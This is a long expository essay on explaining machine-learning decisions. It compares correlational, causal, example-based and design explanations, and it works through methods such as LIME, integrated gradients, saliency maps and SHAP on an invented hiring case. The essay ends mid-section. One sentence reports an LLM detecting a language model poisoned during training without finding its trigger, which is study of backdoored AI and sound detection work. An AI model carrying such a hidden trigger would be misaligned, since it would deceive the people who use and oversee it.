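# Ways of explaining algorithmic decisions: correlations, causes, examples and model structure

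## Algorithmic decisions and two sources of explanation

Employers, lenders, hospitals and courts use computer programs to help decide whom to interview, who gets a loan, which tumour looks malignant and who is likely to reoffend. Developers build most of these programs with machine learning. They give a computer the records of past cases instead of writing out rules, and the computer works out a formula that fits those cases. The formula may predict well, yet the person it concerns, and often its developers, may be unable to say why it gave one answer rather than another. Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, try to find the reasons.

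Those reasons can come from two places. A data-driven explanation comes from analysing data, either the program's inputs and outputs or the records on which developers trained it. An example is "Applicants with short job histories mostly fail." A non-data-driven explanation comes from developers' choices about how the program represents a case, its mathematical form and its objective. An example is "The program adds up two numbers about each applicant to predict a manager's rating."

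More than 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank job applicants, according to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses the records of one vendor, pymetrics, covering about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers. On average, the vendor's algorithms recommended against 41.8% of applications, and hiring managers were unlikely to look at those any further.

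### How a hiring algorithm works

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), an article on American discrimination law, explains that a hiring algorithm is two programs, a trainer and a screener. The trainer uses past cases to produce a formula. The screener is that formula, which takes one applicant's details and returns a prediction. The screener follows mechanically from the choices that went into the trainer, although people who fear that an algorithm might do anything usually have the screener in mind.

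Those choices start with a table. Each row is someone the firm hired in the past, because nobody knows how the other applicants would have done. Some columns hold features, which are facts the firm knew when the person applied, such as years in earlier jobs or a test result. Another column holds the target, the outcome that the formula is to predict. Managers say they want good workers, but no formula can predict who will be good until someone defines "good" as a number. In the article's example of a police force, if the builders choose arrests as the target, the formula will rank applicants who resemble officers with many arrests above those who would have got on well with the neighbourhood.

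Vendors generally leave the choice of target to the client. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019), a survey of vendors' websites, found eight vendors that built assessments from data on the client's past and current employees. Clients' targets included performance reviews, sales figures and time in the job. At pymetrics, applicants play online games, and for each job the vendor trained a model to distinguish the game play of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database. A high score means that an applicant plays like those employees. Whether they are good at the job depends on which employees the client chose.

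Alidaee, Khanna and Koning (2026), in *Learning about Markets from Models*, describe a hiring platform in Mexico that trained a separate model for each firm. New employees answered 42 questions through a chatbot, on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and the firm later recorded whether they were still there after 90 days. The platform had data on gender, age and education but kept them out of its models. At least 85% of the time, each model ranked a worker who stayed at its own firm above one who left, but it did no better than chance at the other firms. So the same answers can earn a high score at a coffee chain and a low one at a clothing retailer. An explanation of that difference needs to include which firm's records each model learned from, as well as the applicant's answers.

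To fit the formula, the builders next choose a measure of error, and the computer searches for the feature weights that minimize it. A common choice is the mean squared error, which is the average across all rows of the squared gap between outcome and prediction. People have little influence at this stage. If left-handed officers did as well as right-handed ones, handedness drops out of the formula, whatever the builders believed about it. Careful builders then test the formula on rows they had held back, since a formula can fit its training records by picking up chance patterns in them.

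The trained model is a formula that computes a score from an applicant's features. A threshold then turns the score into a decision. At pymetrics, the scores ran from 0 to 1 and the usual threshold was 0.5.

### Nora's application

An invented case, small enough to check by hand, can illustrate all these steps. The applicant, Nora, comes from *Mathematical Decisions & Non-causal Elements of Explainable AI* (2019), in which the philosopher Kasirzadeh imagines an algorithm rejecting her although she is competent. The numbers used here are not from that paper.

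A company has records of four past employees. Each record contains the employee's tenure (years spent in earlier jobs), their score on an entrance test, and the rating a manager later gave them. The company chooses tenure and test score as the features, the rating as the target, and squared error as the quantity to minimise.

| Employee | Tenure (years) | Test score | Later rating | Score from the formula | Rating minus score |
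|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 16 | 18 | −2 |
| B | 2 | 6 | 8 | 10 | −2 |
| C | 4 | 8 | 18 | 16 | +2 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 14 | 12 | +2 |

The method of least squares looks for the two weights, and a constant to add, that bring the sum of the squared errors as low as it will go. Here the constant comes out at zero and the formula is

score = 2 × tenure + test.

Every error has size 2, so the squared errors add up to 16, and any other choice of weights and constant gives a larger sum. For example, one point per year of tenure and one per test point, plus a constant of 4, would give a sum of 24. The company hires anyone who scores 14 or more. The formula is rough, so D, whom the manager rated 14, would score 12 and fall below the threshold.

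Nora has a tenure of 2 years and a test score of 8. She also has a three-year career break, which the model doesn't use as an input. Her score is 2 × 2 + 8 = 12, and the company rejects her.

The other applicants average 4 years of tenure, a test score of 6 and a one-year break. A person with exactly those figures scores 14, which is just enough to get in. Among applicants, each additional year of break is associated with half a year less tenure, while test scores are unrelated to both. People with long breaks therefore tend to score lower, even though the formula doesn't include the break. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* warns more generally that a model that formally excludes a characteristic may still use another that is correlated with it.

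### What a why-question asks

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) surveys what philosophers and psychologists have found out about explanation. Miller takes an explanation to be an answer to a why-question, and argues that such questions nearly always contain a hidden comparison. People ask why one thing happened *rather than* another. Philosophers call what happened the fact and the alternative the foil.

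What counts as an answer depends on the foil, the alternative to what happened. Miller gives the example "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The answer "Because she was hot" works if the alternative was to leave the door closed, but not if it was to turn on the air conditioning, because being hot is a reason to do either.

The explanation of Nora's rejection likewise depends on the alternative she has in mind. If she asks why the company rejected her rather than hiring her, the answer is that her tenure and test result left her score two points short of 14. If she asks why it rejected her rather than sending her file to a recruiter, her tenure is irrelevant, and the answer is that the company had decided to let the score determine the outcome. She might also ask why it rejected her when it once hired B, who had the same short tenure and a worse test result. Neither factor explains the difference,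 which arose because the company hired B before it had a formula.

Miller reports a scheme by the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber that separates these cases. A person may ask about a plain fact or about a contrast. The contrast may be between two properties of one thing (rejected rather than hired), two things (Nora and B), or one thing at two times, as it would be if Nora had applied before and got in. Van Bouwel and Weber doubt that every plain question implies a foil, because someone who is merely curious may want the whole causal story. It is usually clear which contrast a rejected applicant means, though, and a contrast is usually easier to explain because the explainer needs only what differs between the two cases.

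### One case or all cases, afterwards or as it stands

Explanations can also be local or global. A local explanation covers one decision or a few similar ones, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour on every possible input. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) applies this distinction to simplified models that researchers fit to complicated ones. A local approximation can be accurate around one applicant and wrong elsewhere, so it misleads recipients who don't know where it stops holding. The distinction hardly matters in Nora's case because a year of tenure adds two points for everybody. If the company had used a formula that ignored tenure beyond five years, "one more year adds two points" would be true for Nora but false for A.

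A second distinction cuts across this one. Some models are transparent, meaning that a person can read and follow them directly, as Nora can redo her own sum. For others, somebody has to run an additional analysis after training, which produces a post-hoc explanation. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe this as the difference between how a model functions inside and how it behaves. They add that transparency can concern the whole model, its separate parts, or the procedure that trained it.

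Zhong's (2026) *GFGE*, a framework for describing explanation methods step by step, classifies the steps instead of the methods. One kind of step is reading a rule or weight that the model uses. Another is fitting a substitute model or calculating how much each feature contributed, even if the calculation uses the model's internals. TreeSHAP, a method for decision-tree models, reads the structure of the trees and then computes contributions from it. Zhong concludes that only one part of TreeSHAP is post-hoc, which seems right.

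*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) conjectures that if useful local post-hoc explanations exist for every case, the model must be simple. If that holds, a complicated model will always leave some people without a useful explanation of their own case. The conjecture depends heavily on what "useful" means, and the paper identifies defining it as the main difficulty.

### Kasirzadeh's two classifications

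Miller limited his survey to explanations that cite causes. Kasirzadeh objected that this omits a good part of why an algorithm decides as it does. Her 2019 paper breaks Nora's question into five: which features caused the rejection, which correlated with it, what statistical assumptions and what objective shaped the formula, what part the training data played, and which measurable features were used to represent Nora.

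Three kinds of explanation are data-driven. A correlational explanation identifies which features go with which outcomes, such as short tenure with rejection among applicants. A causal explanation identifies what produces what. One might be that Nora's career break shortened her tenure and so lowered her score. An example-based explanation compares her with other cases. Kasirzadeh's example is Aron, who got the post with a CV very like Nora's except that he had stayed longer in his jobs. In 2019 Kasirzadeh also classed counterfactual explanations as data-driven. These describe what would have had to be different for the decision to change. For example, with three years of tenure instead of two, Nora would have scored 14.

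The non-data-driven kinds of explanation start from the set-up. A structural explanation describes the form in which a case reaches the algorithm. The algorithm receives only two numbers about Nora, so nothing else about her can affect her score. Statistical and optimality explanations, which Kasirzadeh treats together, cite the assumptions and the objective that produced the formula. The formula with the constant of 4, whose squared errors came to 24, would have given Nora 2 + 8 + 4 = 14 points and the job. The company does not use it because it set out to make the sum of squared errors as small as possible. Kasirzadeh ranks all these kinds of explanation from the most global (structural) to the most local (example-based) and holds that they complete one another.

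Two years later, Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, kept the example of Nora but changed the categories. The paper replaced the data-driven group with "feature-based token explanations", where a token is a particular case such as Nora's rejection, and the other group with design explanations, which cite choices made in building the system.

| Kind of explanation | 2019 | 2021 |
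|---|---|---|
| Correlational | Data-driven | Feature-based |
| Causal | Data-driven | Feature-based |
| Counterfactual | Data-driven, among the examples | Feature-based, together with causes |
| Prototypes and similar cases | Data-driven, among the examples | Feature-based, among the examples |
| Role of the training data | A question without a level of its own | Design |
| Representation of the person | Non-data-driven (structural) | Design |
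| Statistics and optimisation | Non-data-driven | Design |

The first of two important changes is that counterfactuals are now grouped with causes instead of examples. Prototypes, which are cases chosen to represent a group of similar ones, are still grouped with examples. Moving counterfactuals makes sense because "With three years of tenure Nora would have got the job" involves only Nora, unlike the comparison with Aron. It means that the decision depends on her tenure, which is close to a causal claim.

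The other change is that training data now counts as part of design. Kasirzadeh's reason is that people decide what goes into a data set. If it covers only applicants under 24, the algorithm will learn different patterns than it would from applicants of all ages. An explanation that cites the company's choice of records is therefore a design explanation. But finding out how much Nora's score would change without B's record requires a calculation on the records, so that explanation is data-driven. "Design" in 2021 therefore doesn't mean the same thing as "non-data-driven" in 2019, because training data can feature in both design and data-driven explanations.

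### Weights that come from data and need none to read

The coefficient of 2 on tenure is hard to classify under either scheme. It came from four employees' records, so it looks data-driven. But anyone who has the formula can read it without seeing the records, so it also looks like a fact about how the program works.

Karimi (2026), in *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, divides explanations differently, by whether they concern the data, the model or the decision. LIME is a method that alters a case slightly many times, records how the output changes and fits a simple model to the results. Kasirzadeh (2019) classes it as correlational and hence data-driven, while Karimi classes it as an explanation of the model, since it describes how inputs turn into outputs. Both classifications are correct, because Kasirzadeh's is based on where the explanation came from and Karimi's on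 what it concerns.

This is only a curiosity in a model with two weights. But a neural network, a model that passes its input through layers of weighted sums, may have thousands or billions of weights, and it takes experiments to find out how much someone can learn from them alone. *Weight Oracles* (2026) cites earlier work by Unterthiner and colleagues, who used summary statistics of trained networks' weights to predict almost perfectly how well the networks perform, without running them on any data.

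Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, tried to recover what a network had learned. They simulated 20,000 patients with a bleed around the brain and planted a relationship in the data that no medical knowledge would suggest. In one version, the risk of death rose once a meaningless laboratory value passed 6. They trained small networks on such data and gave the weights to GPT-6 Astra, a large language model made by OpenAI, along with the meaning of each input but none of the patient data. Without tools, Astra found the planted relationship in all 12 attempts on networks of 353 weights, but became unreliable at 3,457. With a calculation tool, it succeeded in all 39 attempts, on networks of up to 38,401 weights. It did equally well in the subset of these runs where the tool hid the weights and returned only the network's predictions for inputs Astra chose.

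Someone with the weights but no patient records could therefore find a pattern that originated in those records, and so could someone with neither, who could only enter cases and observe the outputs. These were small networks with simple planted patterns, and reading weights has so far revealed less in other cases. Goworek (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, found that Astra mostly reads the input layer, the first set of weights. In 10 of 10 runs, Astra identified a language model poisoned during training, but it never found the trigger for the bad behaviour and could not describe the behaviour.

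The distinction between data-driven and non-data-driven explanations therefore classifies methods of finding an explanation better than it classifies the facts they find. For example, someone who isn't allowed to see Nora's formula, but knows that it is a weighted sum plus a constant, can work it out by scoring three made-up applicants. An applicant with zeros for both features scores 0, one with only a single year of tenure scores 2, and one with only a single test point scores 1. These inputs and outputs give the same formula that the company's programmer reads on the screen. To learn why a year of tenure earns two points rather than one, both people would also need the four employees' records and the company's decision to minimise squared error.

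## Associations between inputs and outputs

The simplest data-driven explanations report which inputs go with which outputs. For example, applicants with a three-year career break score 12 on average, compared with 14 for all applicants. This association doesn't show that the break lowered a particular applicant's score. Nora, who has a three-year break, scores 12 and would still score 12 if she deleted it from her application.

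Someone who knew nothing else about an applicant could still use the break to predict the score, because the break is correlated with short tenure. To find out whether the formula uses an input, one has to change only that input and run the formula again.

In *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026) distinguish several meanings of importance. A feature's marginal importance is how much it improves predictions on its own, compared with always guessing the average. Its conditional importance is how much it adds once all the other features are known. For predicting the company's scores, the break has some marginal importance but no conditional importance, because tenure and test result already fix the score exactly. A feature can also have conditional importance but no marginal importance. In one of their examples, the outcome is the product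 of two independent inputs that each average zero, plus noise. Neither input helps predict the outcome alone, so a search for single inputs associated with the outcome would miss both.

### Shuffling a column

Permutation importance measures how much worse a model predicts when one feature's values are shuffled. The analyst needs the model and a table of cases with known outcomes. The analyst computes the model's error, shuffles the feature's values among the cases, and computes the error again.

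importance of a feature = error with its column shuffled − error with the original table

In the company's records, the squared errors add up to 16. If A and B swap tenures, A's score falls from 18 to 10, B's rises from 10 to 18, and the sum rises to 144. The sum averages 80 over all possible shuffles of tenure and 32 over all possible shuffles of the test result. Subtracting the original 16 gives an importance of 64 for tenure and 16 for the test result.

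Tenure comes out four times as important although its weight is only twice as large. This is because, for a linear formula fitted by least squares, the average importance depends on the square of the weight, multiplied by how much the feature varies (Hooker and Mentch, 2019, *Please Stop Permuting Features*). Nora also couldn't tell from the importance score whether more tenure helps or hurts.

### Drawing a curve

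A partial dependence plot shows the direction of the association between a feature and the model's output. The analyst picks a value for the feature, assigns it to everyone in the table, and averages the model's outputs.

PD(v) = average over all people of f(v, that person's other features)

Setting one input to a value v for every applicant, averaging the model's outputs, and repeating this for many values of v gives a curve. Applicants average 6 on the test, so the curve for tenure is 2v + 6, which is 10 at two years and 14 at four. The curve for the career break is flat at 14.

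*Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) contrasts the partial dependence plot with a marginal plot, which averages the outputs only of people who have the value v. For the break, a marginal plot would fall from 15 for people with no break to 12 for people with a three-year break. It would therefore show the association between the break and the output, even though the partial dependence plot shows that the formula doesn't use the break.

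Partial dependence can produce combinations of inputs that no real person has. If the company's model also used age, the plot at 30 years of tenure would include 22-year-olds with 30 years of experience. A flexible model has no training data on such people, so its output for them is little better than a guess. Shuffling a column causes the same problem. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of retired children and people who finished high school before they were born.

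Apley's remedy is accumulated local effects, or ALE. The analyst cuts the feature's range into short intervals. For the people in each interval, the analyst changes the feature's value from the lower edge to the upper edge and averages the change in output. The ALE curve is the running total of these averages from left to right.

ALE(v) = sum, over the intervals up to v, of the average of [f(upper edge, other features) − f(lower edge, other features)]

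Subtracting a constant then makes the curve average zero. Each person's value moves by at most one interval, so the altered cases stay realistic. The curve for tenure rises by 2 a year, and the curve for the break is flat. Apley tested the methods on two nearly equal inputs, one with a straight-line effect and one with a curved effect. ALE recovered both effects well from a tree model and from neural networks, while partial dependence was often far off.

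When inputs interact, it can be unclear which curve is right. If a model multiplies two correlated inputs that each average zero, partial dependence gives a flat line for each, while ALE gives a parabola. Apley doesn't think either is clearly more meaningful, and recommends looking at the two inputs together.

### Importance when inputs are correlated

Hooker and Mentch tested permutation importance on simulated data with ten inputs whose weights they knew. Five inputs had a weight of 1, and two of those five were strongly correlated with each other. With random forests (averages of many decision trees) and neural networks, the method ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above an input with a weight of 1.2. With linear models, it ranked the inputs correctly. Shuffling the values of one input in the pair creates combinations that never occurred in training, and the more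 flexible models give erratic outputs for them.

Borgonovo and colleagues used the same simulation with a restricted shuffle. They predicted each feature from the others and shuffled only the part the prediction did not explain, after a transformation that keeps values within their usual range. In a linear regression of Boston house prices with interaction terms, one feature's importance fell from about 220 under ordinary shuffling to 0.72 under the restricted shuffle.

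However, the two papers define an input's true importance differently. Hooker and Mentch count an input with a weight of 1 as equally important whether or not it is correlated with another. Borgonovo and colleagues calculate that the true importance of each input in the pair drops from 0.167 to 0.033 when the correlation rises from 0 to 0.9, because each already carries most of the other's information. The first definition measures how strongly the formula responds to an input, which is what a rejected applicant usually wants to know. The second is more useful to a company deciding whether it can stop collecting a test result.

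### A straight-line fit around one case

These methods describe a model's behaviour across a whole table. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, explains a single output. It needs only the case and the ability to run the model. When it fits its simple model g, here a linear one, to the outputs for the altered copies of the case, it gives more weight to copies closer to the original. The fit makes this sum as small as possible:

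sum over copies z of w(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², with w(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is the distance between a copy z and the original case x, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. A limit also keeps the number of features in g small. The result is one weight per feature.

One copy of Nora might have three years of tenure and a test score of 8 (14 points), and another might have two years and a test score of 9 (13 points). The fit gives 2 points per year of tenure and 1 per test point, whatever the width, because the company's formula is linear.

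For text, LIME removes words instead of changing numbers. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a program that distinguished online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The explanation of one post highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The example supports using LIME, since someone who saw only the accuracy figure would probably have concluded that the program worked.

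The width of the neighbourhood starts to matter when the formula is nonlinear. Suppose the company ignored tenure beyond five years and employee A has six. Copies of A with five, six and seven years all score the same, so a narrow fit gives tenure a weight of 0. A fit to copies with three to nine years, all counted equally, gives about 0.57 points per year. Each fit is correct for its neighbourhood. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no linear fit may be faithful if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the case, and they suggest reporting how well g matched the model on the copies.

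### Gradients and integrated gradients

If the neighbourhood shrinks to a single point, the weights become the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with each feature.

gradient for feature i = ∂f/∂xᵢ

For Nora, the gradient is again 2 for tenure and 1 for the test. The gradient is quick to compute for neural networks, but it describes only the effect of tiny changes in the inputs. For example, under the formula that ignores tenure beyond five years, A's gradient for tenure is 0, although 10 of A's 16 points come from tenure.

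Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, consider this a serious fault. They argue that if two cases differ in one feature and get different outputs, that feature should receive a nonzero number. Their method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference case b, called the baseline, to the case x.

attribution of feature i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the line from b to x

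For A, with a baseline of zeros, the gradient for tenure is 2 for the first five years and 0 for the sixth. The average gradient is 10/6, and multiplying it by six years gives tenure an attribution of 10 points. The attributions always add up to the difference between the outputs for x and b, a property called completeness.

The result depends heavily on the baseline, as Nora's case shows.

| Baseline | Its score | Nora's tenure | Nora's test | Total |
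|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero tenure, zero test score | 0 | +4 | +8 | +12 |
| Average applicant (4 years, test 6) | 14 | −4 | +2 | −2 |
| Applicant with 2 years, test 10 | 14 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

Nora fell short because of her tenure when compared with the average applicant, but because of her test when compared with a successful applicant who had the same tenure and a better test. The baseline works like the foil in a why-question, and the formula can't determine which comparison Nora has in mind. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero, such as a black image for a program that recognises objects, but there is no obvious equivalent for a job applicant.

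Integrated gradients also depends on the choice of a straight-line path from the baseline to the input. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is zero for both, and the case has values of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients credits the first input with the whole output, while a method based on Shapley values splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that preferring either is somewhat subjective, but they also argued in 2017 that integrated gradients was the only method of its type to treat interchangeable inputs alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that others have found counterexamples to the 2017 uniqueness claims, and prove uniqueness from different sets of conditions. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude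 that every attribution method depends on choices of this kind, and want researchers to report them along with the results.

### Heat maps and randomised weights

In an image, each pixel is a feature, and colouring the pixels by their gradients produces a heat map, also called a saliency map. One variant, guided backpropagation, drops negative values while working back through the network. Another, Grad-CAM, takes the gradient at a late layer and gives a coarser map. The maps often highlight the object a person would look at, which makes them persuasive.

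In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels, and compared its maps with those of one trained on the correct labels.

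Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test, since their maps changed substantially when the model's weights were randomised. Guided backpropagation maps stayed the same even when all the weights were random. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. A bird's outline remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, but the signs, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the class, almost immediately became unrelated to those in the original map. An edge detector, which uses no trained model, produced pictures strikingly similar to some of these maps.

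Later work complicates this verdict. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes depends on the task. When an image contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. In *READ* (2026), a study of video models, randomising the weights substantially changed the maps from every method tested. But one method, Layer-CAM, gave similar maps for different classes, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.77. Such maps depend on the weights but do little to explain why the model chose one class rather than another.

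### Tests against a known answer

Randomisation can show that a map doesn't depend on the model, but not that the map is correct. For that, researchers need models whose workings they already know. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) build small networks by hand. One computes a weighted sum, like the company's formula, and in another some features cancel the effect of others. The correct attributions can be worked out from how each network was built, whereas a trained network might have learned something its developers didn't intend. Testing attribution methods on these networks also exposed a discrepancy in how a popular software library implements one of them.

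Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, trained networks and measured the true importance of each part of the input by changing it. On a table with three features, plain gradients scored 0.98 for agreement with the truth, where 1 is perfect, while integrated gradients scored 0.64 and LIME 0.56. But the "truth" here was the effect of lowering a feature by one hundredth of its range, which is almost the definition of a gradient. The other two methods compared each feature with zero, so they partly measured something different. On bird silhouettes, where the researchers removed whole parts such as wings, no method scored above 0.38.

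Two tests from 2026 planted a misleading mark in images and reached different results. In one test, the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) added a marker to one corner of the training images of one class. The trained model was 98% accurate on marked images and 63% accurate on clean ones. For marked images, the brightest point was in the marker's corner in 96% of saliency maps and 100% of Grad-CAM maps. For a model trained without the marker, the brightest point was rarely in that corner.

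Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, put a translucent watermark on 80% of dog pictures and 20% of cat pictures, so that a network could learn to use it to tell the animals apart. They trained other networks on pictures where the watermark was equally common for both animals, or absent. Five explanation methods, including integrated gradients, gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance in all three cases. Whether a test picture had a watermark explained 45–67% of the variation in that importance, while whether the watermark had been a useful clue in training or equally common on both animals explained only 2–3%.

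Much of the disagreement may arise because Clark and colleagues didn't test plain gradients or Grad-CAM. Integrated gradients multiplies each gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline. If the baseline is black, bright pixels get large values almost regardless of what the network learned. Consistent with this, when the researchers reversed the coding so that dark pixels had high values, integrated gradients gave the watermark less importance in the networks trained with it.

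A map can also score well because of how a scene happens to be composed. In *READ*, a map that always highlighted the centre of the frame did well at locating objects, although it used neither the video nor the model. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), which reports a negative result for heat maps on detectors of AI-made images, therefore recommends comparing maps with the best trivial alternative instead of a random one.

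Changing the pictures gave Clark and colleagues good evidence that their first network used the watermark. The network ranked a random dog picture above a random cat picture 92% of the time when watermarks were mostly on dog pictures, and 79% when they were equally common on both.

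## Dividing a score among features with Shapley values

Nora scored 12, two points below the average applicant's 14. Shapley values divide such a gap among the features. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a way to share a team's earnings among its members according to what each contributed. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) describes how researchers applied this idea to models, treating the features as the team members and the model's output as the earnings. SHAP, a software package that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, made this method one of the most popular ways of explaining a single output.

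### The formula and its axioms

If the members join the team one at a time, each can be given the amount by which the earnings rise when they join. That amount can depend on who is already there, so each member's share is the average over every possible order.

Shapley value of i = average, over all orders, of [v(those before i, plus i) − v(those before i)]

Here v(S), the value function, is what a set S of members earns without the others. Many orders put the same members ahead of i. Grouping them gives the usual formula for M members, in which |S| is the number of members in S:

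φᵢ = sum over all sets S without i of [|S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S plus i) − v(S)]

With three members, the weight is 1/3 for joining first, 1/3 for joining last, and 1/6 for joining after either one of the others.

The Shapley value is the only way of sharing the total that satisfies all four of Shapley's axioms. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the total, the same property that is called completeness for integrated gradients. Symmetry requires equal shares for two members who add the same amount to every group. The dummy axiom requires that a member who adds nothing to any group gets nothing. Linearity requires that if the team plays two games, each member's share of the combined earnings is the sum of their shares in the two.

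Each extra feature doubles the number of sets. Three features make 8 sets and thirty make more than a billion, and Aas and colleagues put the practical limit at about ten features. Lundberg and Lee's approximation, Kernel SHAP, therefore samples some of the sets and fits the shares to them by weighted least squares. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) computed exact values for a class of models that includes simple decision trees, and found that SHAP's approximations almost never ranked the features in the same order as the exact values.

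### What it means for a feature to be absent

A team can work without one of its members, but the company's formula can't produce a score without a value for tenure. The analyst therefore has to decide how to define v(S) when S leaves out some features.

In the marginal version, the analyst keeps Nora's values for the features in S, fills in the rest from randomly chosen applicants, and averages the scores. In the conditional version, the analyst averages the scores of only the applicants who match Nora on S.

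marginal: v(S) = average of f(Nora's values for S, a random applicant's values for the rest)

conditional: v(S) = average of f over applicants who have Nora's values for S

For Nora's three features, counting the career break as one of them, these are the results:

| Features in S | Marginal average | Conditional average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 14 |
| Tenure | 10 | 10 |
| Test | 16 | 16 |
| Break | 14 | 12 |
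| Tenure and test | 12 | 12 |
| Tenure and break | 10 | 10 |
| Test and break | 16 | 14 |
| All three | 12 | 12 |

In the marginal column, adding tenure always lowers the average by 4, adding the test always raises it by 2, and adding the break changes nothing. The Shapley values are therefore −4 for tenure, +2 for the test and 0 for the break. The first two match Nora's integrated gradients with the average applicant as the baseline, because for a weighted sum both methods multiply the weight by the person's difference from the average. Tenure's value is negative because Nora has less tenure than the average applicant, not because more tenure would hurt her.

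In the conditional column, learning about the break before tenure lowers the expected score by 2, because applicants with a three-year break have 3 years of tenure on average instead of 4. Learning about it after tenure changes nothing. The break comes before tenure in half of the orders, so its Shapley value is −1. Tenure lowers the expected score by 4 if it comes before the break and by 2 if it comes after, so its Shapley value is the average of the two, −3. The test still gets +2. In both versions, the values add up to −2, the gap between Nora's score and the average.

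The −1 assigned to the break doesn't breach the dummy axiom, even though the company's formula doesn't use the break. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) point out in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that the axioms apply to the value function, not to the model. The conditional value function does depend on the break.

The conditional values also depend on which features the analyst lists. If the break is left off the list, both versions give −4 and +2, because tenure and test are unrelated. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, show the same effect in health records of 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, leaving out body mass index. When they added body mass index to the list of features to explain, the conditional version gave it a substantial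 share and the other features' shares shrank, while the marginal version gave it nothing.

### Arguments for each version

Aas and colleagues want v(S) to be the best estimate of the output for someone who knows only the features in S. Under squared error, that estimate is the conditional average. A recruiter who knows only that Nora took a three-year break should expect a score of 12. The marginal version gives 14 because it treats breaks and tenure as independent. They warn that assuming independent features can give very wrong explanations even for a linear model.

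They also propose combining the shares of features that depend on one another. In Nora's case this removes the disagreement, since tenure and break together get −4 in both versions. But combining them also hides that the formula uses only one of the two features.

Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal version on causal grounds. They separate a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the program, and count only the entered numbers as causes of the output. A clerk could enter a different break for Nora without changing the entry for her tenure, and her score would stay at 12. Setting an input like this is an intervention. The marginal version computes its effect on the expected output, and the analyst doesn't need to know how breaks and tenure affect each other in the world.

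The simplest example from Janzing and colleagues is a model that returns the first of two inputs and ignores the second. The inputs always match, and are equally likely to be 0 or 1. When both are 1, the output is half a point above average. The conditional version credits each input with a quarter of a point, while the marginal version credits the first input with the full half point. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional averages and used marginal ones as a shortcut. Janzing and colleagues think the shortcut was correct, and that attempts to replace it with better conditional estimates, including the one by Aas and colleagues, make SHAP worse.

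Experiments have not settled the matter, because each side measures accuracy against its own definition. Janzing and colleagues tested the marginal and conditional versions on linear models and found the marginal one more accurate. But they defined the true attribution as a feature's weight times the distance of its value from the average, which is the marginal formula. Aas and colleagues use "true Shapley values" to mean the conditional ones, which they try to approximate.

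Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, makes a more convincing argument against conditioning, concluding that it treats correlation as causation. With two correlated features, the conditional value is the average of the values that two opposite causal assumptions would give. If breaks shorten tenure, Nora's break should get −2. If short tenure leads to breaks, it should get 0. The conditional method gives −1 without requiring anyone to decide which is true, whereas causal Shapley values require the analyst to state an assumption.

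Rozenfeld concedes that the marginal version, like shuffling a column, runs the model on people with impossible combinations of features, but considers this a practical problem that one can often reduce. That may be optimistic for flexible models, given Hooker and Mentch's results. The problem doesn't arise for the company's formula, because a weighted sum applies the same weights to every input, whether or not such a person could exist.

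### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues argue that the right version depends on what the explanation is for, and illustrate this with two experiments.

The first used loans from LendingClub, a website where people lend to one another. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, to predict whether a borrower would default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, once with each version. Then they set up to ten features to their average values, one at a time in ranked order. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the ranking from the marginal version, which they call "true to the model".

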